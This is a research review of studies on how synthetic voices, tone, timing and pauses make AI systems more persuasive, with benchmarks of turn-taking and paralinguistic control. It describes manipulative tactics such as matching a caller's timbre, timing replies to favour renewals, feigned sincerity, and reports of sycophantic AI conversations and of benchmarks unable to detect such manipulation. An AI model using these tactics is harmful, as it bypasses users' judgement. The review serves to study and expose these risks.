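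Positive and neutral tones came out as more persuasive than negative ones. But only favourable reviews were read in a positive tone and only unfavourable reviews in a negative one, so comparing those two tones also means comparing different words. A like-for-like comparison sets each emotional tone against a neutral reading of the same kind of review. For favourable reviews, a cheerful voice was no more persuasive than a neutral one. For unfavourable reviews, a neutral voice was more persuasive than a sad or frustrated one, and put people off the product more.

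Listeners' comments suggest why the neutral voice did so well. Some thought it sounded objective, though others found it boring. One suspected that an enthusiastic voice was trying to sell something.

Age and gender affected persuasiveness only in combination. Listeners found a middle-aged female voice less persuasive than either a middle-aged male voice or a younger female one, though both differences were small (*d* of about 0.4). Pias and colleagues created the impression of age partly by changing pitch and speed, so the result also concerns prosody. They had planned to include voices of people in their sixties but dropped them because listeners in earlier tests struggled to tell how old those voices were.

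The combination of the voice's age and gender had no direct effect on how likely people were to buy. Pias and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which some voices seem more persuasive and people who find a voice persuasive are more inclined to follow its advice. However, participants judged the products before the voice, so someone who already liked a product may have concluded that the voice was convincing.

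*Building Trust Through Voice* (Pias, Freel and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same team, used the same data to study trust. Positive and neutral tones made a voice more attractive than negative tones did, and people who found the voice attractive trusted the assistant more. Age and gender had no significant effect on trust. Both papers draw on the same 335 participants, so their agreement is not a replication.

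### Familiar, smiling and lifelike voices

A machine's voice can also be made to resemble a particular person's. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, studies timbre, the quality that distinguishes voices of the same pitch and loudness. In June 2026 the University of Cincinnati's *UC research* described her finding that people are more easily persuaded by voices similar to their own.

Hyun's team first compared the voices of people pitching on the television show *Shark Tank* with those of the investors, and found that investors were more likely to back people who sounded like them. The article gives a figure of more than 7,000 pitches over 14 seasons, which is more than 500 a season, so it presumably counts each investor's decision separately. In more than 2,000 Kickstarter campaigns, speakers did better when their voices were close to the average for their target audience.

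These are real financial decisions, but the speakers also differed in what they said and what they were selling. An investor who sounds like an entrepreneur may also share her accent or background, and may prefer her for that reason. Four experiments with advertisements address this more directly. According to the University of Cincinnati, listeners trusted voices similar to their own more, even when they had no other reason to think the speaker credible.

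This matters for voice AI because software can, according to Hyun, copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. A caller explaining her problem has usually spoken for that long before the agent first replies. The agent could then shift its timbre towards hers, and a transcript would not show the change. A voice's similarity to the listener's is no evidence of whether an offer is good, so any effect it had on her decision would be a clear example of influence that bypasses judgement. It has not yet been shown that an agent could do this during a live call without the caller noticing.

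Smiling changes how a voice sounds, and there is some evidence that this affects trust. Pias and colleagues describe an experiment by Torre and others in which people played an investment game with advice from a voice agent. They trusted the agent more when it sounded as if it were smiling. The smile in a synthetic voice is a setting, so it doesn't reveal intentions as a person's smile may.

Mateusz Dubiel and two colleagues suggested in 2024 that the fidelity of a synthetic voice could work as a dark pattern, and that changes of pace and pitch might be effective tactics. In an earlier experiment by Dubiel, listeners found a synthetic voice more truthful when it spoke like a debater than when it spoke like a storyteller. A company could make a comparison unfair without saying anything inaccurate by reading its own product's description in its best voice and a competitor's in an older, flatter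 one.

### Waiting for a typed answer

A slow machine can seem more thoughtful, although people who answer slowly tend to seem less sincere. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people complete writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that answered only in text. Each answer began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group.

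Participants rated the answers for thoughtfulness on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The length of the wait had no significant effect on how much they trusted the information.

All three groups used the same model, GPT-4o, and the longer waits involved no extra thinking, because the software held the finished answer in memory until the time was up. Yet of the 140 people who noticed a delay and commented on it, about 31 per cent took it as a sign that the machine was thinking or processing. Another 14 per cent suspected a technical problem. A deliberate delay like this gives a false impression of effort, even if the developer never claims that the machine is thinking.

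The chatbot wrote each answer live, so participants did not all read the same text. Random assignment should mostly average out differences between the answers, but Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose actual waits had been too long, which weakens the random assignment a little. They also cite a stricter comparison by Lee and others, in which people using image generators sometimes rated identical pictures higher when the pictures took longer to appear.

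Delay changed what people thought of the answers but had no detectable effect on what they did. Participants sent about as many messages and copied about as much text at every delay. These actions don't test persuasion, because nobody recorded whether participants followed the chatbot's advice. Another experiment, by Park and others, suggests that they might have. It found that slower responses made people trust an algorithm's advice more and follow it more closely when the advice was accurate.

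### Silences that fit the conversation

A machine can also vary its delays to suit what the user has just said. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that did this for *Hear You in Silence*. They watched ten videos of counselling sessions and classified 289 moments by how the counsellor used silence or an immediate reply, then gave the chatbot eight strategies. If a user asked directly what to do, it answered at once. If a user wrote that she would never get anywhere, it might wait five or six seconds and then ask about small changes she could try. If a user was intensely distressed, it could stay silent for up to 16 seconds and invite her to breathe.

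Fifty people tried either this chatbot or one that always answered as soon as it could. Both chatbots replied in text, although the silences came from spoken counselling. Each participant read two short stories and then asked for help as the main character, once about a career and once about a relationship.

In the career conversations, the varied pacing raised "affective trust", the feeling that the chatbot cared, from 4.73 to 5.45 on a 7-point scale. The effect was not significant in the relationship conversations. "Cognitive trust", or confidence in the chatbot's competence, did not change significantly in either scenario, but people found the paced chatbot more human and its conversations smoother in both.

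Jiang and colleagues suggest that signs of careful thought matter more when people want practical advice as well as sympathy. This is plausible, but they tested each scenario separately, and a significant result in only one doesn't establish that pacing works differently in the two. They also ran 12 tests, six ratings in each scenario, so a result as borderline as the one for trust (p = 0.024) could easily be chance.

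The experiment did not hold the chatbots' wording constant. The paced chatbot had extra instructions about what to say with each silence, such as gently restating a confused remark. It also displayed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly", while the other chatbot displayed only "Thinking..." and "Answering...". Jiang and colleagues used a computer to compare the meaning of the two chatbots' replies and found no significant difference. But replies with the same meaning can still differ in warmth, which would affect how people answer a question about caring.

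One of the three questions on affective trust also asked whether the chatbot's "response pace" made it seem caring. Anyone who noticed and liked the pauses was almost certain to give a higher score, so the result reflects both whether people liked the pacing and whether it made them trust the chatbot.

Jiang and colleagues also report that people disclosed more about themselves to the paced chatbot, judging by measures such as message length and the number of emotional words. This may matter more than the ratings, because disclosure is a behaviour. It could help the user of a counselling service, but a seller could use the same pauses to draw out people's worries and exploit them later.

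### Waiting for a spoken answer

Spoken conversation seems to allow much less delay. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to nine animated characters, including a shop manager and a hotel receptionist. The characters answered aloud after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

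When nothing filled the wait, people found the characters less competent and less engaging after a 6.5-second delay than after a 1.5-second one. They also felt more uncomfortable and were less willing to talk to the characters again. At the end, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest as their least favourite.

Some characters filled the wait by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see..." At the two longer delays, people thought these characters gave a meaningful answer sooner, although the actual wait was the same. The gesture and words did not significantly improve people's other impressions of the character. A loading icon with a sound made no significant difference to any of their impressions.

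The reading and listening experiments gave people different tasks, so they don't establish that people like slow machines when they read and dislike them when they listen. Someone may expect a chatbot to need nine seconds to criticise a difficult decision, but not expect a receptionist to need that long to find a booking. A silent character in a headset is also more ambiguous than a chat window with a pulsing cursor, which shows that the software is still running.

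The shortest delay in this experiment was about seven times the average gap in human conversation. Maslych and colleagues could not shorten it because their cascaded system needed about 1.5 seconds to produce an answer. Full-duplex models can respond much faster, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent might use the differences of a few tenths of a second that carry so much meaning between people.

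### Choices, ratings and replication

The five main experiments differ a good deal in how closely they bear on persuasion by voice:

| Experiment | How the machine communicated | People | Same words in each condition? | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded speech | 36 | Nearly | Choices and ratings |
| Pias and colleagues | Recorded speech | 335 | Only in some comparisons | Ratings |
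| Tan and colleagues | Typed chat | 240 | No, written live | Ratings and use of the chatbot |
| Jiang and colleagues | Typed chat | 50 | No, different instructions | Ratings and what people typed |
| Maslych and colleagues | Live speech | 54 | No, written live | Ratings and preferences |

Only Zhang and colleagues found that a machine's delivery changed which option people chose, and their participants spent no money. The other experiments rely mainly on ratings, which can be a poor substitute for observing behaviour. Tan's participants rated the slower answers higher but used the chatbot in the same way whatever its speed. Zhang's participants said they liked enthusiastic voices for shopping, but the authoritative voice influenced their choices most. A company that measured only how much people liked its voices could therefore miss the one with the most influence on their choices.

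The effect on choices is also far larger than the best evidence from human speakers suggests. Van Zant and Berger's persuasive readings raised the share choosing a recommended task by only five percentage points, compared with 55 to 59 points for the authoritative synthetic voice. Machines may be better at persuading by voice, or a styled voice may have more influence on people who know nothing about the options and have nothing to lose. But small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, and 36 people is far too few for a precise estimate.

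The finding with the most support from other research is that long silences harm people's impressions of a speaking machine. Earlier experiments used scripted answers, recordings or a hidden human operator, and Maslych and colleagues found that the result also held in free conversation with a language model. The idea that a delay can make a machine seem thoughtful has support from the work on image generators, but not from a repeat of the same experiment.

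None of these studies provides such support for the authoritative voice. Pias and colleagues come closest. They found that a neutral voice was about as persuasive as a cheerful one, but they did not test an authoritative style or record any choices. A proper replication would use identical sentences, read every option in the same voice and recruit several hundred new listeners. Preparing it with a speech synthesiser would cost very little.

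## Randomised trials of live conversation with speaking AI

In most of the experiments with synthetic voices, people listened to a recording and then rated it or clicked on an option. In a live conversation, they can object or change the subject, and the AI composes its answers as it goes. Recent trials have found that speaking with an AI for a few minutes can shift people's opinions. It is less clear how much delivery contributes, because most of the researchers varied something else, such as which side the AI argued for.

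### Male and female callers

In 2026 Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and several colleagues published a trial in which an AI phoned people to argue about politics. They recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). Each person first answered questions about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of the two issues and a male-sounding or female-sounding caller.

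Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the trial, adds that the calls lasted two or three minutes. The cascaded system was built on GPT-4o and used 14 synthetic voices. The AI asked for the person's view, then gave several arguments for the opposite side. On average, people moved towards the side it argued for. The male and female voices were about equally persuasive.

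This comes close to a matched-words test in live conversation. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' summary, reports that every caller worked from the same prompt, so the wording could differ between calls only by chance or because people replied differently to a man's voice than to a woman's.

The trial was also large enough that finding no difference is informative. With roughly 2,150 people hearing each kind of voice, a simple comparison would usually detect a difference of about a tenth of the typical spread in attitudes. The persuasive readings in Van Zant and Berger's experiments shifted attitudes by 0.15 to 0.28 of that spread, so a gender difference of that size would probably have shown up.

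The result also bears on pitch. In Guyer's laboratory experiments, lowering a recording's pitch made it more persuasive, and Dolan mentions 2015 research in which voters preferred political candidates with lower voices. Male voices are usually much lower than female ones, so if low pitch were persuasive in itself, the male callers should have done better. However, listeners may judge a voice against others of the same gender, in which case a deep female voice would still count as low.

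People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. The researchers assigned the issue at random, so the difference probably comes from the issue itself or from the arguments GPT-4o made for each side. Women changed their views more than men, but other differences between the two groups could explain this.

*The Sound of Persuasion* reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век describes the same result more cautiously, as a small drop in persuasiveness that was found in an exploratory analysis of separate groups and needs further testing. The more cautious description seems right, since a difference found this way could easily be due to chance.

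The participants changed their views despite knowing beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller didn't repeat this during the call. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam scenarios. How persuasive people found the caller best predicted whether they would comply, regardless of whether they took it for a person or a machine. This fits poorly with the suggestion from the Chinese debt-collection study that people feel less bound by promises to a machine, although agreeing to an imagined request is much easier than paying a debt.

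### Fitting the voice to the call

Averaging results across all calls could hide the fact that a voice helps in some and hurts in others. Hu, Yu and Liang (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, argue that companies should match the voice to the situation rather than look for the one voice people like best. They report five randomised field experiments with 123,946 outgoing calls by chatbots. The voice features they consider include emotional tone and the speaker's apparent age and gender. They also consider what a sentence does, such as making a request or a promise, which is a matter of wording.

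The idea of fit is consistent with the Mandarin experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which an urgent voice lowered people's trust in factual statements. It would also explain why a female voice might do worse with one political argument than another. But fit can explain almost any pattern after the fact, so researchers need to say in advance which voice suits which call to test the idea convincingly.

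If Hu and colleagues are right, a company could use a reassuring voice for complaints and a brisk one for renewals. A regulator who tested only the average effect of each voice might then find nothing unusual.

### An AI that takes a side

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's opinion. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (had not gone far enough) to 10 (had gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough with one group and that it had gone too far with another, and they assigned it no view for the third. They did not instruct it to persuade anyone. A fourth group recorded their own views instead, which helped to separate the effect of the conversation from that of thinking about the subject.

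| AI's assigned view | Change in opinion, in points | Offered new evidence | Addressed the person's own reasons | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| None | −0.37 | 73% | 74% | 98% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 52% | 87% |

The changes are relative to the fourth group, and a negative number means a move towards "not far enough". The percentages are shares of conversations.

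The AI moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, even when it was not assigned a side. Frantzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already leaned that way, which would also explain why it argued that side better. When assigned to argue that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of 92 per cent of the people who agreed with it, but only about 25 per cent of those who disagreed. It also hedged more and changed the subject more often. The researchers acknowledge that there may instead be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far.

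Sycophancy here means reinforcing the user's opinion without really challenging it, for instance by praising the user's insight or softening an objection until it has no force. It was present in most conversations but had no detectable link with opinion change. The estimate was −0.05 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. That margin is larger than the effect of the "too far" conversations, so the trial can't rule out a meaningful influence. It is wide partly because so few conversations lacked sycophancy, only around 40 of the 452 if the three groups were about the same size.

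People had a more pleasant experience with a sycophantic AI. They also felt that it agreed with them more, and found it more persuasive. Yet the three groups found the AI about equally persuasive, even though it changed their opinions by different amounts. Zhang's participants were also poor judges of which voice would influence them.

Frantzi and colleagues distinguish what the AI argues from how it manages the conversation, including its tone. But they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the conversations from transcripts, which leave out most of the delivery. They also did not deliberately vary the voice or timing. A synthesiser may read cautious sentences in a more hesitant tone, so delivery could still have differed between the groups.

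The researchers call their system full-duplex because people could interrupt it. Its design was closer to that of a cascaded system, since GPT-4o wrote text and a separate synthesiser read it aloud.

### Weeks of use

The main long trial of spoken AI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examined loneliness and dependence. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or on any subject the person liked.

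At first, people who used either voice seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. These advantages shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. In all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

The researchers assigned the voice but not how much people used the chatbot. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the results for heavy users don't show that heavy use caused the harm. The comparison between the voices is more reliable, and it gives little support to the fear that an expressive voice makes people dependent. But the chatbot composed its answers live, so the engaging and neutral versions could have differed in wording as well as tone. The trial also did not test whether the chatbot could talk people into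 anything with either voice.

Frantzi and colleagues worry that if one conversation can shift opinions, the cumulative effect of daily use could be substantial. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. The trial assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

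Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. This applies only partly to a voice agent that makes calls, because the agent chooses the subject and can bring up defence spending itself. The person can still hang up, though, and Busby's participants had agreed to join a study, unlike someone who gets an unexpected political call.

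### Voice against text

In 2024, OpenAI compared how much GPT-4o and human speakers changed people's political opinions. According to its *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 3,800 people in American states with safe Senate races either heard a political audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. The AI's clips shifted opinions 78 per cent as much as the human clips did, and its conversations 65 per cent as much as the human conversations. A week later, the AI's effects had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for voice and just within its medium category for text.

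GPT-4o has since been retired, so this result is mainly of historical interest. In text, later models have been more persuasive than even very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

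In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited another version of the AI to messages about as long as a debater's, sent about as slowly. This version's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

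The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. Speech would remove some of that advantage, because nobody can take in a spoken answer all at once. The following table compares the typed replies with a person or machine speaking at 148 words a minute, the speed at which Guyer's listeners thought most carefully:

| Persuader | Words in a reply | Time taken | Words a minute |
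|---|---|---|---|
| Debater typing | 54 | 95 seconds | 34 |
| AI typing under human limits | 51 | 92 seconds | 33 |
| AI typing freely | 294 | Under 1 second | Limited by the reader |
| Speaker, short reply | 54 | 22 seconds | 148 |
| Speaker, long reply | 294 | 119 seconds | 148 |

A caller is unlikely to sit through a two-minute answer without interrupting. In the text experiment, an AI that wrote six replies of average length would have produced about 1,760 words in 14 minutes. In Frantzi's spoken conversations, the person and the AI together produced about 1,310 words in ten minutes. The text AI therefore produced about as many words a minute as both speakers combined, partly because Frantzi and colleagues capped the length of the spoken AI's replies.

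Even so, the experiment probably exaggerates what an AI would lose by speaking. The limited version produced 33 words a minute, and a voice agent can speak more than four times as fast. Human persuaders also speed up when they talk instead of typing. Speech could therefore eliminate the AI's lead over a skilled salesman but leave it nearly as persuasive as before, and its persuasiveness is the customer's main concern.

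The paper's most striking result is that, in text conversations, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Canvassers presumably do most of their work by talking, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

Information is also only a partial explanation. After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The limited AI's messages were both shorter and slower than the ordinary AI's, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost persuasion came from the missing words and how much from the wait of a minute and a half.

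### Trust and attention

A voice may make up for some of the lost information in other ways. Frantzi and colleagues cite concerns that spoken AI increases trust and emotional attachment. Templeton and colleagues found that quick replies can make two people sound closer to each other, and a text chatbot that answers at once may not give the same impression. A listener may also miss a weak argument because they can't skim or go back to check a doubtful figure, as someone reading a 294-word message can.

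On the other hand, someone on the telephone may take in very little because they are driving or cooking. It is also unclear whether more trust leads to more persuasion. In Frantzi's trial, people liked the sycophantic conversations better, but there was no sign that those conversations changed their opinions more.

Some of conversation's persuasive advantage over a single message doesn't depend on voice. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a typed conversation with an AI was 41 or 52 per cent more persuasive than a single message, depending on the model. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of the conversations with GPT-4o remained. The effects of voice AI that OpenAI measured in 2024 had nearly disappeared within a week. The studies used different questions and methods, so the comparison is weak evidence that spoken persuasion fades faster.

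Direct comparisons of voice and text would be much better evidence, but few exist. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with one group of 24 people in speech and with others in text. The speech group changed their views significantly more than a control group whose conversations were on an unrelated topic (p = 0.002).

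This trial adds little to the comparison with text because it compared spoken persuasion with no persuasion on the topic. It shows that a speaking AI can persuade, but not whether it persuades better or worse than a writing one. The 24 people could also read a transcript on the screen as they listened, so the AI had some of the advantages of writing. The reported group sizes imply that the control group had only nine people.

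*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) compares spoken and written debates, but it measured the range of ideas people expressed, not whether they changed their minds. Spoken debates were about 263 words longer and more repetitive, but they covered a wider range of ideas even after the analysis adjusted for length. These are associations, so people who debated aloud may have differed from those who typed. Still, the study suggests that speech doesn't always produce less material than typing, because people may be willing to talk for longer. The researchers did randomly assign the AI a male or female voice, but this made no difference to any outcome.

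### The missing trial

None of these trials isolates the timing of a speaking AI. Busby and colleagues varied the gender of the voice, and Fang and colleagues compared an engaging voice with a neutral one. The features Hu and colleagues name include emotional tone but not reply gaps or interruptions. Maslych and colleagues did change the delay before a spoken answer, but they measured what people thought of the character, not whether it could persuade them.

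No trial yet seems to have changed only an AI's reply gaps, pauses or interruptions in live conversation, keeping its wording the same, and measured what people then believed or agreed to. None of the persuasion trials used a model that continuously decides when to speak, such as GPT-Live.

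## What current tests of voice models measure

Most standard tests of speech models measure what a model understands, how clearly it speaks or how well it answers questions. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (De Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025) sorts such tests by what they measure, what a model must be able to do to take them, and what testers need to run them. It lists prosody and interaction among the areas with limited coverage. Tests of delivery mostly examine turn-taking, expressive speech or safety.

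### Speed and takeover

Testing of how full-duplex models take turns began in 2025 with Full-Duplex-Bench, according to Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*. Its two main measures are the takeover rate, which is how often the model starts speaking within a fixed time after the user falls silent, and latency, which is how long the model takes to start. Suppose testers play a model five recordings:

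| Recording | What the user does | When the model speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finishes a question | After 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | Finishes a question | After 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | Finishes a question | Never |
| 4 | Pauses in mid-sentence | After 0.4 seconds |
| 5 | Pauses in mid-sentence | Only once she has finished |

The takeover rate is 67 per cent after finished questions, where it should be high, and 50 per cent at pauses, where it should be low. The average latency after a finished question is 0.4 seconds. A model that starts speaking at every silence would score perfectly on finished questions and fail completely on pauses. Moshi comes close, taking over at more than 98 per cent of pauses. It still ranked second of 11 systems when Shamsaie and Modarressi reproduced this style of scoring, because it typically answered in 0.26 seconds.

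Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026), in *TURNBENCH*, used 30 hours of conversation between voice actors, with three people labelling each stretch of speech. They tested how well 14 systems could tell the end of a turn from a pause within it. These are some of the results:

| System | Turn ends detected | Pauses mistaken for turn ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, silence setting | 96% | 53% | 0.28 seconds |
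| OpenAI Realtime, semantic setting | 30% | 2% | 0.79 seconds |
| VAP, a model that predicts who will speak next | 85% | 6% | 0.37 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 66% | 2% | 1.23 seconds |
| Moshi | 23% | 4% | 0.70 seconds |

The two OpenAI rows are settings of the same product. One responds to silence alone, and the other also checks whether the words sound finished. A business that chose the first would have an agent that starts speaking during about half of its callers' pauses, even if nobody there wanted it to interrupt.

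TurnBench's interruption test measures whether a system notices when a person interrupts it. Jiang and colleagues could not run this test on full-duplex models, because a live model may not be talking when the recorded person breaks in.

### Timing that fits the speaker's intent

Shamsaie and Modarressi built a test called TACT to account for the fact that a fast reply is not always a good one. Someone who asks "Why do I even bother?", for example, may not want an answer. The test has 9,728 short episodes, most of them from recorded conversations. At least three people labelled each episode as one of six cases: the speaker wanted an immediate answer, a considered answer or a backchannel such as "mm-hm"; wanted no answer because the question was rhetorical or they were still holding the floor; or abandoned the turn.

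For each kind of intent, the researchers estimated when people respond, if they respond at all. Let H(t) be the share of people who have responded by time t, and P(t) the chance that the model has. The penalty for bad timing is

∫ w(t) [P(t) − H(t)]² dt

where the weight w(t) is largest around the times when people usually respond. After a rhetorical question, TACT puts the chance that a person says nothing for five seconds at 85 per cent, so H never rises above 0.15. If a model always answers within 0.3 seconds, P is 1 from then on, and the difference between them is at least 0.85 at every later moment. After a question that calls for an immediate answer, H soon approaches 0.95, and the same quick reply costs the model very little. The full score also takes in the length of the reply and any overlap.

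On TACT, the best system, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, just ahead of a Gemini model on 0.46. People scored 0.86, short of 1 mainly because the test compares each reply with a general pattern and individuals vary. Moshi dropped from second place to tenth. People answered rhetorical questions within a second 7 per cent of the time, while even the more cautious models answered that quickly in more than 60 per cent of cases where a quick answer was out of place. TACT's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human judgements of timing, compared with 0.46 for the older measures.

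Shamsaie and Modarressi also gave the models a profile of each speaker, including how long the speaker usually pauses, and then replaced it with the profile of someone with opposite habits. The models' timing barely changed, which suggests that they were not yet adjusting their silences to individual speakers. However, the researchers only tested whether a model would do this to be a better listener.

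### Smooth for whom?

Full-Duplex-Bench, TurnBench and TACT all reward a model for taking turns smoothly, but none measures whose interests the timing serves. TACT uses human behavior as its standard, and people also use timing to get their way, so a model that copied a skilled salesman's timing exactly could score very well.

Averages can also hide uneven treatment. Suppose one agent always answers after 0.5 seconds. Another answers after 0.2 seconds when a caller's remark leans towards renewing and after 0.8 seconds when it leans towards cancelling. If the two kinds of remark are equally common, both agents average 0.5 seconds. The second agent has the pattern that made the internet provider's agent look suspicious, but a tester would find it only by sorting the replies by which way the caller was leaning.

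These tests also focus on what a model does while the user is talking or just after she stops. They do not score the silence an agent leaves after asking the caller a question, or a pause before a word like "lose".

### Instructions to interrupt or stay silent

*Instruct-FD* comes closer to the question of what a deployer could make a model do. It gives a model an instruction about turn-taking and then plays it a user's side of a conversation. The test has 912 cases, such as a user who contradicts herself when the model has been told to interrupt contradictions. Six systems took it, and Gemini did best overall, following its instructions in 64.4 per cent of cases:

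| Instruction | Range across six systems | Gemini | Gemini's change from having no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent while the user speaks | 7–91% | 72% | +4 points |
| Backchannel at suitable moments | 0–50% | 50% | +43 points |
| Interrupt when something specific happens | 2–12% | 6% | None |
| Keep talking when the user backchannels | 40–98% | 72% | +7 points |
| Respond when the user interrupts | 5–86% | 86% | +12 points |

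The last column matters because a model may appear to obey an instruction when it would have behaved that way anyway. Fun-Audio-Chat had the highest score for silent listening, 91 per cent, but scored slightly higher without the instruction. Gemini's backchannels are a much clearer case of obedience. People given the same cases chose the right action 90 per cent of the time, but their task was easier because they only had to pick actions from a list, not perform them.

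A deployer could therefore prompt one of these systems to say "mhmm", but could not rely on a prompt to make it interrupt. Models often said something suitable only after the user had finished. This gives callers some protection against a company that wants its agent to cut them off when they try to cancel, but probably not for long, since developers have good reasons to make models better at interrupting. A tutor, for instance, should be able to stop a student who has made a mistake. A deployer may also be able to cause interruptions without a prompt, for example by using the OpenAI setting that reacts to silence alone.

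The results provide less evidence about deliberate silence, because the instruction to listen applies only while the user is speaking, and none of the five instructions requires a model to wait before answering or to leave a silence after an offer. The six systems did not include GPT-Live-1, whose developers advertise control over its pace and conversational style.

### Sounding sincere on request

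*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can speak in a requested way. Its 1,001 spoken requests cover about 100 features, including a slow pace, a pause after a given word, and a confident or sincere tone. In some, the model must change its delivery partway through a sentence, and in others it must respond suitably to how the user sounds.

Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each answer with one from the same rival model, so the scores are relative. On the English requests, Gemini Audio scored 65 out of 100, GPT Audio 49 and the Chinese model Doubao 31. On the Chinese requests, Doubao led with 71. The models did worst on changes within a sentence. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, may well do better.

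A high score on this test means that a model can sound sincere when told to, whether or not it has any reason to. Goupil and colleagues' results suggest that a confident tone would also make the model seem more honest. The test counts sounding sincere on demand as a skill, which it is for an audiobook narrator, but a sales agent could use it too.

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reply suits the user's tone. A user says, for example, "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", once happily and once angrily. A good reply to the first might share her excitement, and a good reply to the second might ask what worries her. On a scale from 1 to 5, a system that ignored tone scored 3.18. Gemini scored 3.55 and GPT-4o's audio model scored 3.40, so hearing the user's voice directly improved their scores very little.

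Training made a much larger difference. Yang and colleagues raised the score of an open model, Kimi-Audio, from 2.35 to 3.96 by training it on good examples. They then built an automatic judge to rate how well a reply's content and style suited the user. Training the model to earn higher ratings from this judge raised its score to 4.38. The researchers did not reward the model for sales, but their results show that a reward can shape a model's speaking style as well as its words.

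### Hearing a vulnerable caller

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on a risk that only the voice reveals. One request is "How do I use a power drill to make holes in the wall?" The model should answer an adult but tell a child that she needs an adult's help. In other cases, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. The researchers also reminded every model that the right answer might depend on how the speaker sounded.

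GPT-4o-Audio directly answered all the child-voice requests, as though an adult had asked, and 95 per cent of the slurred ones. Gemini-3-Pro directly answered 60 per cent of the child-voice requests and 24 per cent of the slurred ones. When the researchers wrote the cue into the text, for instance by adding "The speaker is a child", the safest text model answered directly in only 8 per cent of the child cases and none of the slurred ones.

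When Wang and colleagues asked, the leading models usually identified the child or the slurred speech correctly, so they could evidently perceive the cue, but they did not adjust their answers to it. This fails to protect vulnerable callers. It may also make them a little harder to exploit, because an agent that sold harder to people who sounded drunk or confused would have to act on the same cue. Kimi-Audio's improvement suggests that training could teach models to act on it, which would help them protect these callers but could also make the callers easier to exploit.

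*VoxSafeBench* could not detect a model that exploits users through how it speaks. The cue the model must respond to is in the user's voice, but a text model judges only the words of the reply. A model could pass by telling a child to find an adult, even if its tone made using a drill sound irresistible.

### Machines as judges of tone

Software can measure the pause before a reply from a recording, but whether a voice sounds pushy is a matter of judgement. Human listeners are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use audio models as judges.

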